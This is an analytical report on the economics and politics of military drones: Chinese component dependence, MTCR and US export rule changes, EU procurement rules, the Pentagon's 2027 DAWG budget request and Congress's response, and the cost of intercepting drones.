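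China's share of Ukraine's drone component imports fell from nearly 90 per cent in early 2024 to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025, with most of the rest coming from the European Union. These figures probably overstate the change, because Ukrainian firms buy Chinese parts through intermediaries in Poland and elsewhere, and customs data may record some of those parts as European. All but one of the 30 manufacturers in the survey still imported something from China, and the Kyiv Independent reports that only 5 per cent of one trade association's members used no Chinese parts.

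**The United States** has relied on purchasing and import rules. A December 2019 law bars the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or certain other parts, and the Pentagon keeps a "Blue List" of drones and components that comply. In December 2025 the communications regulator also barred imports of all new foreign drone models. It then exempted some drones and components made outside China, and ChinaTechNews.com's *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026) reports that the regulator plans to extend those exemptions to January 2028. These rules give American makers a protected market but don't by themselves create factories. In July 2025 three leading American makers could together produce about 48,000 small drones a year, about as many as Ukraine now makes in four or five days. American magnet production was expected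 to meet only about 10 per cent of the country's demand in 2025.

**Taiwan and Europe** supply useful parts in smaller volumes. Taiwan's Molicel makes battery cells for Ukrainian packs, and Taiwanese companies are good at making the precise mounts that keep cameras steady. But Taiwan expected to make only about 10,000 tactical drones in 2025. Europe has chip factories and some magnet production, and Norway has a large rare-earth deposit that won't be in full operation until 2030.

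### How long can China's advantage last?

China's power may not last, because buyers can stockpile parts, switch suppliers or reroute their purchases. All three work to some extent. Magnets go out of date more slowly than finished drones, and a year's supply for Ukraine and NATO would be small. DRONELIFE notes that designers increasingly let makers swap cameras, radios and sensors as supplies change. Vyriy's chief executive says that buying through third countries adds only 1–2 per cent to the price, although the delays are worse. Western governments have had the same problem with their sanctions on Russia. IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025) found that sanctions cut off some of Russia's suppliers but also sent its buyers to other markets.

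These methods work best while China leaves gaps in its controls. A buyer can't reroute parts through intermediaries if China refuses to sell to them too, and Euromaidan Press' *China blocks Ukraine’s last drone supply route* cites a German report that China has begun to block NATO countries from passing components on. Stockpiles run out in a long war. New suppliers take years to set up, partly because each stage of production depends on another. An American drone executive told Tollast that bringing back chip production also means creating enough demand for packaging and testing plants.

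The higher cost of non-Chinese parts is a smaller obstacle than limited supply. Suppose magnets make up a tenth of the cost of a $15 motor. At ten times the price, they would add $13.50 per motor and $54 per four-motor drone, or 13 per cent of $410. A country at war would readily pay that, but it would struggle to get enough magnets at any price while carmakers and wind-turbine makers compete for them.

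China's advantage is therefore likely to be strongest in the next few years and in a sudden crisis. Each time China cuts off supplies, it weakens that advantage by giving buyers another reason to pay for factories elsewhere. In Snake Island Institute's survey, 77 per cent of manufacturers planned to stop using Chinese components. Complete replacement of Chinese parts seems unlikely this decade, but China would lose much of its power over military drones well before that, once other countries could supply the fairly small share of parts that armed forces need.

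Larger drones already depend on a wider group of countries. Many long-range drones use Austrian Rotax engines, and Türkiye's Akinci uses engines from Ukraine's Motor Sich. Engine suppliers outside China therefore have some power over the makers of these drones.

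## How far do export rules and alliances decide who sells?

Export rules and alliances strongly influence sales of fighters and large drones, but have less influence over sales of cheap drones. American refusals to sell armed drones helped China sell its own in the Middle East, but they explain less of Türkiye's success. There is little sign so far that looser American rules have brought in many new customers.

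### What a buyer gets besides the weapon

A government that buys a fighter depends on the seller for parts, training and upgrades. It also needs weapons that fit the aircraft and radios that work with its allies' equipment, and it often wants the seller's political support. Large drones create similar needs. In September 2026 the value of a proposed American support package for France's MQ-9 Reapers rose to $653 million, according to Großwald's *Federal Register Carries USD 653 Million of MQ-9 Support for France* (2026).

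Arms purchases follow alliances closely. George and colleagues report that in 2021–25 the United States supplied 95 per cent of Japan's major arms imports, 93 per cent of Italy's, Norway's and South Korea's, and 85 per cent of Australia's and the United Kingdom's. Russia supplied almost all of Belarus's. European states other than Ukraine took about 29 per cent of American arms exports, and Japan, Australia and South Korea took another 18 per cent, so nearly half went to established allies. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, which all host American forces, took another 24 per cent.

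These shares don't prove that alliances cause the sales, since allies may buy American weapons because they are good. But allies can penalise a country for buying from a rival. In 2019 the United States removed Türkiye from the F-35 programme because it had bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles. Poland didn't run that risk when it placed large orders with South Korea, which is also an American ally and makes howitzers that fire the same 155 mm shells as NATO's.

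A cheaper rival can still win the sale if the saving is large enough. A buyer gains from changing supplier if:

Q × (p₁ − p₂) > S

Q is the number of weapons, p₁ is the present supplier's price, p₂ is the rival's price, and S is the one-off cost of switching, such as retraining crews and replacing spare parts. In a made-up example, a rival offers 40 fighters for $20 million less each. The buyer would save $800 million on the purchase but lose overall if switching cost $1 billion. If a rival offered 10,000 small drones for $100 less each, the buyer would save only $1 million on the purchase but still gain overall if retraining the pilots cost $200,000.

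### Do cheap drones bind buyers less?

Switching costs protect the United States and other established sellers even if drones become easy to make. An ally that already flies American aircraft can use the same bases, data links and training for American drones. This protection is arguably weaker for cheap drones, which need little of this support. A one-way attack drone flies once, so it needs few spare parts and no overhaul, and a small FPV drone doesn't need an air base. Buyers of these drones can therefore try a new supplier with every order.

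Even larger drones don't always tie the buyer to one supplier. Pakistan had to keep buying Chinese AR-1 missiles for its CH-4 drones despite the missiles' high failure rate, but it later bought Turkish drones too. Jamming may make buyers of small drones more dependent on their suppliers, because an army that needs new software every few weeks relies on whoever writes it.

Newer exporters also try to keep their customers dependent. Between 2001 and 2023, about 24 per cent of Türkiye's drone sales came with a training agreement or led to one within three years, compared with 2 per cent of American sales. Turkish officials have said that exported drones carry GPS trackers and a "kill switch" to stop customers from using them against Türkiye. CNAS (2022) argues that Iran and Türkiye use drone exports to extend their influence, and that this somewhat reduces American influence. A country that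 turns away from American drones may become dependent on a different supplier.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The United States and six other countries created the **Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)** in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 partners, including Türkiye but not China, Israel or Iran. The MTCR isn't a treaty, and each partner applies its guidelines through national law.

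Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains the two categories:

- **Category I** includes complete drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, whether or not they are armed. Partners should have "a strong presumption to deny" exports and make exceptions only rarely. They may not export factories for these drones at all.
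- **Category II** includes other drones with a range of at least 300 km, whatever their payload. Governments have much more freedom to approve these.

The threshold comes from American nuclear planning. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* quotes an account of a 1983 Pentagon working group. A nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state could build would weigh 450–1,000 kg. The group chose 300 km because it was roughly the shortest useful range for a nuclear missile in Korea. Drones came under the rules because people at the time saw them as another way to deliver a weapon, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed Military Systems*.

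The Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg, so it falls in Category I even though its buyers want it for surveillance and conventional strikes. The Congressional Research Service names France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom as recipients of American Category I drones, and all four are MTCR partners.

The Turkish TB2 carries about 150 kg and China's Wing Loong 2 about 480 kg, so both fall below the MTCR's payload threshold. Türkiye's Akinci carries about 1,500 kg. Baykar's exports of it, and its plan to co-produce it in Saudi Arabia, are hard to reconcile with the MTCR guidelines. China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines without becoming a partner. How much they restrict a seller therefore depends largely on how its government interprets them.

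### Did American refusals create openings for China and Türkiye?

The Washington Institute (2025) argues that the strict American reading of export rules kept the most advanced drones from many partners and let China, Türkiye and others supply them instead. CSIS goes further and claims that the policy spurred the drone and missile industries of Türkiye, South Korea and Israel. CSIS wants the United States to export more missiles and drones, so it has a reason to emphasise the harm done by refusing sales.

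There is fairly good evidence that China's entry into the market affected which countries got armed drones. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) compares countries that did and didn't seek or obtain armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and get armed drones. Horowitz and colleagues attribute this to China's entry, which made armed drones easier to get mainly for non-democracies.

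This fits the claim about American refusals but doesn't prove it, because China's drones also cost 50–75 per cent less than broadly similar American models. *China's Drone Diplomacy* lists low prices, the lack of American alternatives and China's more assertive diplomacy as reasons for buying Chinese drones. The Takshashila Institution notes that they sold well even though American drones were technically better.

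Saudi Arabia was one of the biggest buyers of China's drones, but it still got 77 per cent of its major arms from the United States in 2021–25. American refusals are the most likely reason it bought Chinese drones, since it could clearly afford American weapons and generally preferred them. The United Arab Emirates, the other big buyer of Chinese drones, also remained a large customer for American arms.

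The claim is weaker for Türkiye. CSIS says Ukraine was flying TB2s rather than American drones in February 2022 because of MTCR restrictions. Those restrictions may explain why Ukraine had no Reapers, but an American drone as small as the TB2 would also have fallen outside Category I. Poland, a NATO ally, bought TB2s too, although it has also acquired American MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper. For buyers like Poland, price and quick delivery probably mattered more than any American refusal to sell.

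Crisis Group found other reasons for Türkiye's success. Turkish drones are cheap enough to risk on dangerous missions and, according to analysts, better than the even cheaper Chinese and Iranian ones. Turkish companies also seem more willing to share know-how. *How Global Demand for Military Drones is Transforming International Security and Geopolitics* (Feldstein, 2023) likewise attributes the rise of Iran, Israel and Türkiye to a mix of cost, better capabilities and few export restrictions.

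CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones after loosening its export rules in 2020. This suggests that the rules were not the main obstacle, but the change may have been too weak to test that. According to CSIS, the State Department's non-proliferation offices wrote the detailed guidance, and the new process added delays and conditions. American refusals probably let China enter the market, while lower prices let both China and Türkiye keep customers after the rules began to loosen.

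### How the United States loosened its rules

The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) set out the Obama administration's separate policy for military drones. From 2017 the Trump administration asked the other partners in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to relax the rules for slower drones. When they didn't agree, it reinterpreted the rules on its own. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, notes that American arms makers had lobbied for years for this change.

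| Date | Change | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Some Category I drones slower than 800 km/h treated as Category II | Case-by-case approval |
| January 2025 | More discretion to approve Category I exports to certain partners | Strong presumption of denial |
| September 2025 | Military drones reviewed like crewed fighters | Case-by-case approval |
| January 2026 | Easier exports of some civil drones to allies and partners | Military drone rules |
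| August 2026 | Fewer controls on most dual-use drones with under three hours' endurance | Military drone rules |

The September 2025 change was the most important for large military drones because it removed the presumption of denial. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reports that the change would allow sales to countries such as the United Arab Emirates that had struggled to buy American drones. An American official said the aim was to stop ceding the market to Türkiye and China, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

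The two changes in 2026 matter more to makers of small drones. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports* describes the January rule as a response to rapid change in the civil industry. In August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office responsible for dual-use exports, raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. WSGR, an American law firm, expects companies will no longer need a licence to send many of the affected drones to most countries. Companies still can't sell them freely to military users in countries such as China, and drones on the US Munitions List stay under the stricter military rules. State Department backlogs and notifications to Congress can still delay sales of drones on that list, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte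 stärken* (2026).

The sales so far suggest that existing allies are still the main market. Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* puts signed MQ-9B deals at $12 billion, more than five times what Baykar exported in 2025. But some of these deals predate the 2025 policy change. The maker, GA-ASI (2026), says close to a dozen nations use or have ordered the drone and names five, all NATO members: the United Kingdom, Germany, Denmark, Belgium and Poland. Reuters reported that Saudi Arabia had asked for more than 100 MQ-9s. A completed sale of that size would be much better evidence that the policy wins back customers from China.

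The United States has also made it harder for foreigners to sell drones there. On the same day as the August export rule, the White House announced tariffs of up to 100 per cent on imported drones, as DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) explains. CPM Defence Network gives the rates:

- **General rates:** 100 per cent for drones of 25 kg or more, and 25 per cent for smaller drones and components.
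- **EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and Liechtenstein:** 15 per cent.
- **United Kingdom:** 10 per cent.

Türkiye and Ukraine aren't on the list of countries with lower duty rates. A small Ukrainian drone priced at $4,500 would therefore carry a duty of $1,125, unless the Pentagon's purchases are exempt. A duty that large could easily decide a competition between similar drones.

### European money for European suppliers

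European governments buy few arms from each other. In 2021–25, 16 per cent of EU members' arms exports went to other members. The United States supplied 48 per cent of European arms imports, Germany 7.1 per cent and France 6.2 per cent.

The EU is trying to change this with Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a scheme it adopted in May 2025 to lend members up to €150 billion for arms purchases. Parts from outside the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Ukraine may make up no more than 35 per cent of a product's component costs. For more complex weapons, including air defences and drones over 150 kg, the supplier must also be free to change the design without permission from any other country.

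Spread evenly over 2026–30, the loans would come to about €30 billion a year, or roughly $35 billion. That is about 6 per cent of 2025 military spending by European states other than Russia and Ukraine. If equipment takes at most a third of military spending, it is at least 18 per cent of their equipment spending. The content rule applies only to purchases that use the loans, so governments can still buy F-35s with money from their national budgets.

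| Seller | Position under SAFE | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its parts count towards the 35 per cent limit | Supply components, and sell whole weapons to national budgets |
| Türkiye | Can join shared purchases as an EU candidate, but its parts count towards the limit | Produce with European partners |
| South Korea | Can join shared purchases as a security partner, but its parts count towards the limit | Build factories in Europe |
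| Ukraine | Its parts count as European | Sell directly or through joint ventures |

Countries can negotiate better terms with the EU. Talks with the United Kingdom broke down in November 2025 over how much it should pay, but Canada concluded an agreement the next month. Greece opposes such a deal for Türkiye, but the Turkish drone maker Baykar already has another route into the EU market through a joint venture with the Italian arms company Leonardo. South Korea's tank maker plans to produce some of Poland's tanks in Poland. American companies are also adapting. GA-ASI, for example, has agreed to fit missiles from the European maker MBDA to the MQ-9B.

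**Ukraine** has the best terms of the four, but its own export licensing and its use of Chinese parts could stop it from benefiting fully. The battery, flight electronics and motors make up about 59 per cent of the cost of the $410 drone. If they all came from China, the maker would have to replace a large part of them before a European government could buy the drone with a SAFE loan.

SAFE is therefore more likely to move sales from American companies to French, German and Italian ones than to create many new exporters. Distrust of American equipment could have the same effect. CPM Defence Network reports that European buyers have begun to worry that data could be intercepted or manipulated in American drones as well as Chinese ones.

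### Do rules on autonomous weapons restrict trade?

No treaty in force specifically restricts trade in autonomous weapons, but general arms rules cover many of them. *Regulating and Limiting the Proliferation of Armed Drones*, a study from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reviews three sets of these rules: the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Arms Trade Treaty and the Wassenaar Arrangement.

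The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires members to refuse an arms export if there is an overriding risk that the buyer would use it for serious violations of humanitarian law. China joined in 2020, but the United States, Russia, Israel, Iran and Türkiye aren't parties. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement on which military and dual-use goods its members should control. Both can apply to an armed drone whether a person or software steers it. The American dual-use rules that WSGR describes depend mainly on features such as a drone's endurance, range, sensors and military design. More autonomous software wouldn't necessarily make a drone harder to export under any of these rules.

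Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they agreed on non-binding guiding principles, under which states should consider the risk of proliferation when they develop or acquire such weapons. They later asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. The group's drafts have dealt mainly with human control and the laws of war rather than exports.

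A ban on some autonomous weapons could still restrict trade if it covered transfers, but probably only for the states that accepted it. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution that called for progress towards an agreement. If they stayed out, a ban would restrict smaller exporters that joined but leave three of the world's seven largest arms exporters free to sell the banned weapons.

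## Are governments moving money from crewed weapons to autonomous ones?

So far governments have mostly paid for drones out of growing budgets, and few have given up ships, fighters or tanks to buy them. The main exception is the attack helicopter, which several countries have cut partly because of drones. The United States matters most because it spends the most and because the Pentagon asked for far more drone money in 2026 than ever before, though Congress looks likely to provide only a small part of that request.

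### The Pentagon's $54.6 billion request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the office it had set up in late 2025 to develop and buy autonomous systems. DAWG had received $225.9 million for 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, so the request was about 240 times as large. But it was only 3.6 per cent of the $1.5 trillion the Trump administration wanted for defence in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

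The 240-fold increase exaggerates the change, because most American drone spending in 2026 didn't go through DAWG. For 2026, the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. For 2027, it sought about $75 billion for such systems and defences, or four and a half times as much. That comparison is also imprecise, because the 2027 total includes logistics and some munitions.

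Much of DAWG's money wouldn't have bought drones either. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down $53.6 billion of the request:

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Defending against them | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Software that lets drones work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
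| Staff and internal systems | $4.3 billion | 8% |

Oliverio attributes this $53.6 billion to the Drone Dominance programme rather than to DAWG. It is probably the same money, because exactly that much of DAWG's $54.6 billion request was outside the Pentagon's regular budget. The Pentagon planned to spend 85 cents on stopping other people's drones for every dollar it spent on buying its own.

### What happened to Replicator

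DAWG took over from Replicator, an earlier attempt to buy cheap drones in large numbers. The Biden administration announced Replicator in August 2023 and aimed to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that these were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. In September 2024 the Pentagon added a second phase on defences against drones.

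Replicator missed its target. Current and former officials suggested in August 2025 that the military had received hundreds of systems, according to DefenseScoop (2025). T. S. Allen, who ran the first phase, told a Brookings Institution panel that thousands more were under contract and still in production. Aviation Today (2025) reports that he counted this as "mission accomplished", though he was judging his own programme. The exact number is classified. By November 2025 the Pentagon had moved the whole portfolio to DAWG, which was then part of US Special Operations Command, according to The Washington Times (2025).

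The Pentagon struggled to field a few thousand drones in two years under Replicator, which is one reason to doubt that DAWG could have spent $54.6 billion well in its first full year. Newer programmes, however, are ordering somewhat more modest drones in much larger numbers. In December 2025 the US Army said that Drone Dominance's $1 billion would buy about 340,000 small drones, or roughly $2,900 each.

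### Why most of the money stalled in Congress

Only $1 billion of DAWG's request was in the Pentagon's regular budget. The other $53.6 billion, or 98 per cent, depended on **reconciliation**, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed. The Pentagon put $350 billion of its total request into a reconciliation bill, including money for munitions and the Golden Dome missile defence system.

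Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, said that reconciliation money is more flexible and suits one-time increases and fast-changing technology. DAWG's director told a Senate committee in March that the group was already using reconciliation funds (Marks, 2026). But Breaking Defense called the plan to use this money a gamble from the start, because Republicans might lose control of one chamber of Congress in the November elections.

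Before that, in June, two senior Republican appropriators, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, had said they doubted that the Senate would pass the bill. House Republicans proposed a much smaller package in July, with $60 billion for defence. The House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes, but the Senate didn't vote on one before the elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). Republicans who supported higher military spending had objected that the House plan was too small (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026, give its total as $73 billion, including money for intelligence).

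Democrats then won both chambers, which left Republicans about two months to pass the bill alone. President Trump asked them to do so immediately. On 18 November John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said it was still an "open question" whether they had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). Five days later Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said that Congress was out of time for reconciliation and that the final defence total would probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, in *Coons*).

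By 3 December, Congress had still not passed a full-year defence budget, and existing funding was due to run out on 11 December. Thune had taken a procedural step towards a year-end package combining temporary government funding with the annual defence policy bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans were warming to a Democratic proposal to replace depleted munitions and possibly bar money for offensive operations against Iran. Todd Harrison, a budget specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, saw "zero" chance that Congress would approve even the regular $1.15 trillion request.

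A temporary funding bill normally continues the previous year's spending and doesn't allow new programmes to start. DAWG's large increase therefore depends on Congress passing a full-year budget and on how much drone money that budget includes.

### What the Senate appropriators chose to fund

The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill for 2027, released in November, offers the best evidence of what Congress would choose if it couldn't have everything. The committee recommended $1,072.7 billion, almost exactly what the Pentagon had requested for the activities the bill covers. Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists the main items:

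| Item | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | $47.2 billion | Additional purchases and faster production, so not all munitions spending |
| Shipbuilding | $42 billion | Total for the year |
| F-35 fighter | $14.0 billion | $11.1 billion for buying, modifying and sustaining aircraft, and $2.9 billion for research |
| Drones and counter-drone systems | $6.2 billion | Total, including $3 billion added for DAWG's work and $2 billion for a counter-drone task force |

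These figures can't be added together, because the $6.2 billion already includes the $3 billion and the $2 billion. The committee also lists $32 billion for defensive interceptors under air and missile defence, but most of that probably overlaps with the munitions line, which includes Patriot, THAAD and Standard missiles. The drone line leaves out some cheap weapons. The munitions line includes $1.9 billion for new types, among them low-cost cruise missiles.

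Even with those reservations, drones got a small share of the bill. The $6.2 billion is about 0.6 per cent of the total and less than half of what the committee gave the F-35. The committee added $4.1 billion for 25 more F-35s, compared with $3 billion for DAWG.

The bill is more revealing when compared with what the Pentagon had asked for through reconciliation. The committee moved nearly $69 billion of those requests into the regular budget, but it didn't treat them equally:

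| Request | Sought through reconciliation | Included in the Senate's regular budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New multiyear munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 93% |
| Golden Dome | $17 billion | $9.4 billion | 55% |
| DAWG | $53.6 billion | $3 billion | 6% |

When senators had to choose, they kept nearly all of the munitions money and very little of the drone money. They may have had reasons other than a preference for older weapons. Munitions contracts were ready to sign, while Pentagon officials had said little in public about what DAWG was doing, and DAWG, with a budget of $225.9 million, may not be able to spend 240 times as much sensibly. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators complain that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money from an earlier reconciliation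 law almost a year after Congress passed it. They argue that steady annual funding expands production more than one-time payments do.

The committee did postpone some spending on crewed weapons. It funded several ships in instalments, including one Columbia-class and two Virginia-class submarines, and said this would free money for multiyear munitions contracts and other priorities. The Navy still gets the ships, and later budgets will have to cover the remaining cost.

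The House Appropriations Committee gave DAWG $1 billion and the counter-drone task force $1.4 billion (House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*). If the Senate's $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG's work would get $4 billion under the Senate bill, compared with $1 billion under the House bill. Those amounts would be a four- to eighteenfold increase over 2026, but only 2–7 per cent of the Pentagon's request. The Senate committee spread its money across the military services, so DAWG might not control all of it.

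### Would the Pentagon sacrifice traditional weapons?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told the Hudson Institute in June that if budget reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would consider how many "exquisite" (expensive and highly capable) weapons it was willing to give up for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Without the extra money from reconciliation, he said, the Pentagon wouldn't be able to buy as many drones or move as fast.

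The official made this conditional statement while trying to get the extra money, and he named no weapon that he would cut. The Pentagon also needs Congress's approval to move large sums between programmes, and members of Congress tend to protect weapons built in their states. In September Congressional Research Service (2026) compared the defence bills' funding for selected weapon systems with the Pentagon's request. The House had proposed authorising $1.7 billion more than requested, the Senate Armed Services Committee the same amount, and the House Appropriations Committee $3.2 billion less. None of these net changes suggests a large move away from established weapons. House appropriators even restored money for the E-7, a crewed radar aircraft (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*).

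A new military command might have more effect on later budgets. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters. Officials want it to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Drones have had no senior commander to argue for their funding every year, as admirals do for ships. But creating such a command requires a law, and its start-up money was supposed to come from the same reconciliation bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*). A Democratic Congress may be reluctant to give Hegseth the law or the money.

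### Russia, Europe and Asia

Russia has moved furthest towards cheap weapons among the large military powers, but mainly because the war forced it to. Its target of 1,000 Geran-2 drones a day would cost about $12.8 billion a year, or 6.7 per cent of SIPRI's estimate of Russian military spending in 2025. That covers only one type of drone, and Russia may build it for less. Most of the Russian defence budget is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this money would otherwise have gone to tanks or aircraft.

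The drone budgets that other governments have announced are smaller:

| State | Announced money | Rough share of annual military spending |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €10 billion "in the coming years" (October 2025) | 2%, if spread over five years |
| United Kingdom | More than £4 billion during the present Parliament (June 2025) | 1.5%, if spread over four years |
| Japan | ¥100 billion for coastal defence drones in fiscal year 2026 | 1.1% |

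The shares for Germany and the United Kingdom use 2025 spending. Both countries plan to spend more in later years, which would lower these shares. The British figure covers autonomous systems of all kinds, while the Japanese figure covers only one programme, SHIELD, so Japan's total drone spending is higher than this figure.

**The United Kingdom** has the most ambitious official plan for changing its mix of weapons. Its Strategic Defence Review of 2025 proposed that the army get 20 per cent of its striking power from crewed platforms, 40 per cent from reusable drones and 40 per cent from expendable weapons such as shells, missiles and one-way attack drones. But it also supported building up to twelve new crewed attack submarines, which will cost billions of pounds each. Most of the defence equipment budget could therefore still go to crewed weapons even if the army changes as planned.

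**Germany** has also added drones to its purchases of traditional weapons. In October 2025, its parliament approved twenty more Eurofighters and Defence Minister Boris Pistorius announced the €10 billion for drones. Germany has exempted most military spending from its borrowing limit, so its government doesn't yet have to choose between drones and traditional weapons.

**Attack helicopters** are the clearest case of governments giving up a crewed weapon. Japan decided in 2022 to retire its attack and observation helicopters and give much of their work to drones. The US Army cancelled its planned armed reconnaissance helicopter in February 2024, after spending about $2 billion on it, and cited lessons from the war in Ukraine. South Korea dropped a plan to buy 36 more Apaches in 2025, partly because of their cost and partly because of drones. These helicopters are easy to shoot down, and small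 drones can also scout and attack ground forces at fairly short range. Drones are much poorer substitutes for submarines and long-range bombers, so the shift away from helicopters doesn't show that governments will give those up too.

**China** may be shifting money towards drones, but nobody outside its government can measure the shift. China doesn't publish its military spending by type of weapon, and SIPRI has to estimate even the total. China's budget has grown greatly in a decade, so it could be buying many more of both drones and fighters. Counting aircraft at a parade or in satellite pictures doesn't show how the money is divided, because a fighter may cost a thousand times as much as a drone.

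### Do cheap weapons lower total spending?

They could, but only if armed forces don't use the lower price to buy many more. Spending on a weapon is its price multiplied by the quantity:

Spending = P × Q

If the price of a weapon falls by 90 per cent, spending falls only if the quantity bought rises less than tenfold. Hegseth expects the American military to be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions later. At the US Army's average of $2,900 each, a million drones would cost $2.9 billion. At the Shahed's $35,000, they would cost $35 billion, two and a half times what the Senate bill gives the F-35. Whether millions of drones would strain the budget therefore depends mostly on which kind Hegseth means.

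A fighter also lasts for decades, while a one-way attack drone flies once. A government that gave up one $100 million fighter could buy about 2,860 drones at $35,000 each, which is less than three days of Russia's target output. In peacetime it could store the drones, although many would become outdated. In a long war it would have to spend another $100 million every few days to match that output.

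Military spending hasn't fallen in the two countries that use the most drones. Russia's rose in 2025, and Ukraine's reached about 40 per cent of its GDP. This isn't strong evidence against savings, because both are fighting a major war and might have spent even more if they had relied on expensive weapons alone. It does suggest that drones let a state continue a war it couldn't otherwise afford, even if its spending doesn't fall.

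### The cost of shooting down a drone

Defence can absorb whatever the attacker saves. The usual measure is the **cost-exchange ratio**, which is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spent to launch it. For one drone:

Cost-exchange ratio = (m × I) ÷ D

Here I is the price of one interceptor, m is the number fired at each drone, and D is the price of the drone. A PAC-3 MSE, the main modern missile for the American Patriot air defence system, costs about $4 million. Using one on a $35,000 Shahed gives:

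(1 × $4,000,000) ÷ $35,000 ≈ 114

The defender has spent 114 times as much as the attacker. The ratio would be 80 for a $50,000 drone and 200 for a $20,000 one. Air defence crews often fire two missiles at a target to be more certain of hitting it, which doubles the ratio.

Cheaper interceptors change the result completely. These examples use approximate prices and assume that the defender fires two at each $35,000 drone:

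| Interceptor | Price of one | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE missile | $4 million | 229 |
| APKWS guided rocket | $30,000 | 1.7 |
| Small interceptor drone | $3,000 | 0.17 |

Interceptor drones let the defender spend less than the attacker, which is why Gulf states wanted Ukraine's. But the drones have a short range, so a country needs many launch sites and crews to protect a large area. The table also leaves out the cost of radars and of flying an aircraft to launch the rockets. The flight can easily cost more than the rocket.

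It can be rational to fire a missile that costs many times more than the drone it destroys. If a Shahed has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a $100 million radar, shooting it down with a $4 million missile prevents an expected loss of $50 million. The defender may also be much richer than the attacker. The United States spends about 129 times as much on its armed forces as Iran's official budget, so if it spent 114 times as much as Iran on an exchange, it would still use a slightly smaller share of its military spending.

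The bigger problem is the defender's limited supply of interceptors. Lockheed Martin delivered a little over 600 PAC-3 MSE interceptors for the Patriot system in 2025, fewer than the number of Geran-2 drones Russia aims to build in one day. A Patriot missile fired at a drone is also no longer available to stop a ballistic missile, which a cheap interceptor drone can't do, so the defender can lose much more than the price of the missile.

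### Interceptor orders after the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran made munitions shortages an urgent problem for the United States. Mesa cites a Congressional Research Service finding that American operations caused "strategic inventory shortfalls" in munitions. Senate appropriators also wrote that the year's fighting had exposed how limited American stocks were.

The Senate bill's $40.6 billion for new multiyear contracts covers nine weapons. Five are mainly defensive missiles: the PAC-3 MSE, THAAD, the SM-6 and two versions of the SM-3. Three are for hitting land targets, and one is an air-to-air missile that fighters can also use against drones. The published summary doesn't give the amount for each weapon. The total is more than six times the committee's drone and counter-drone line.

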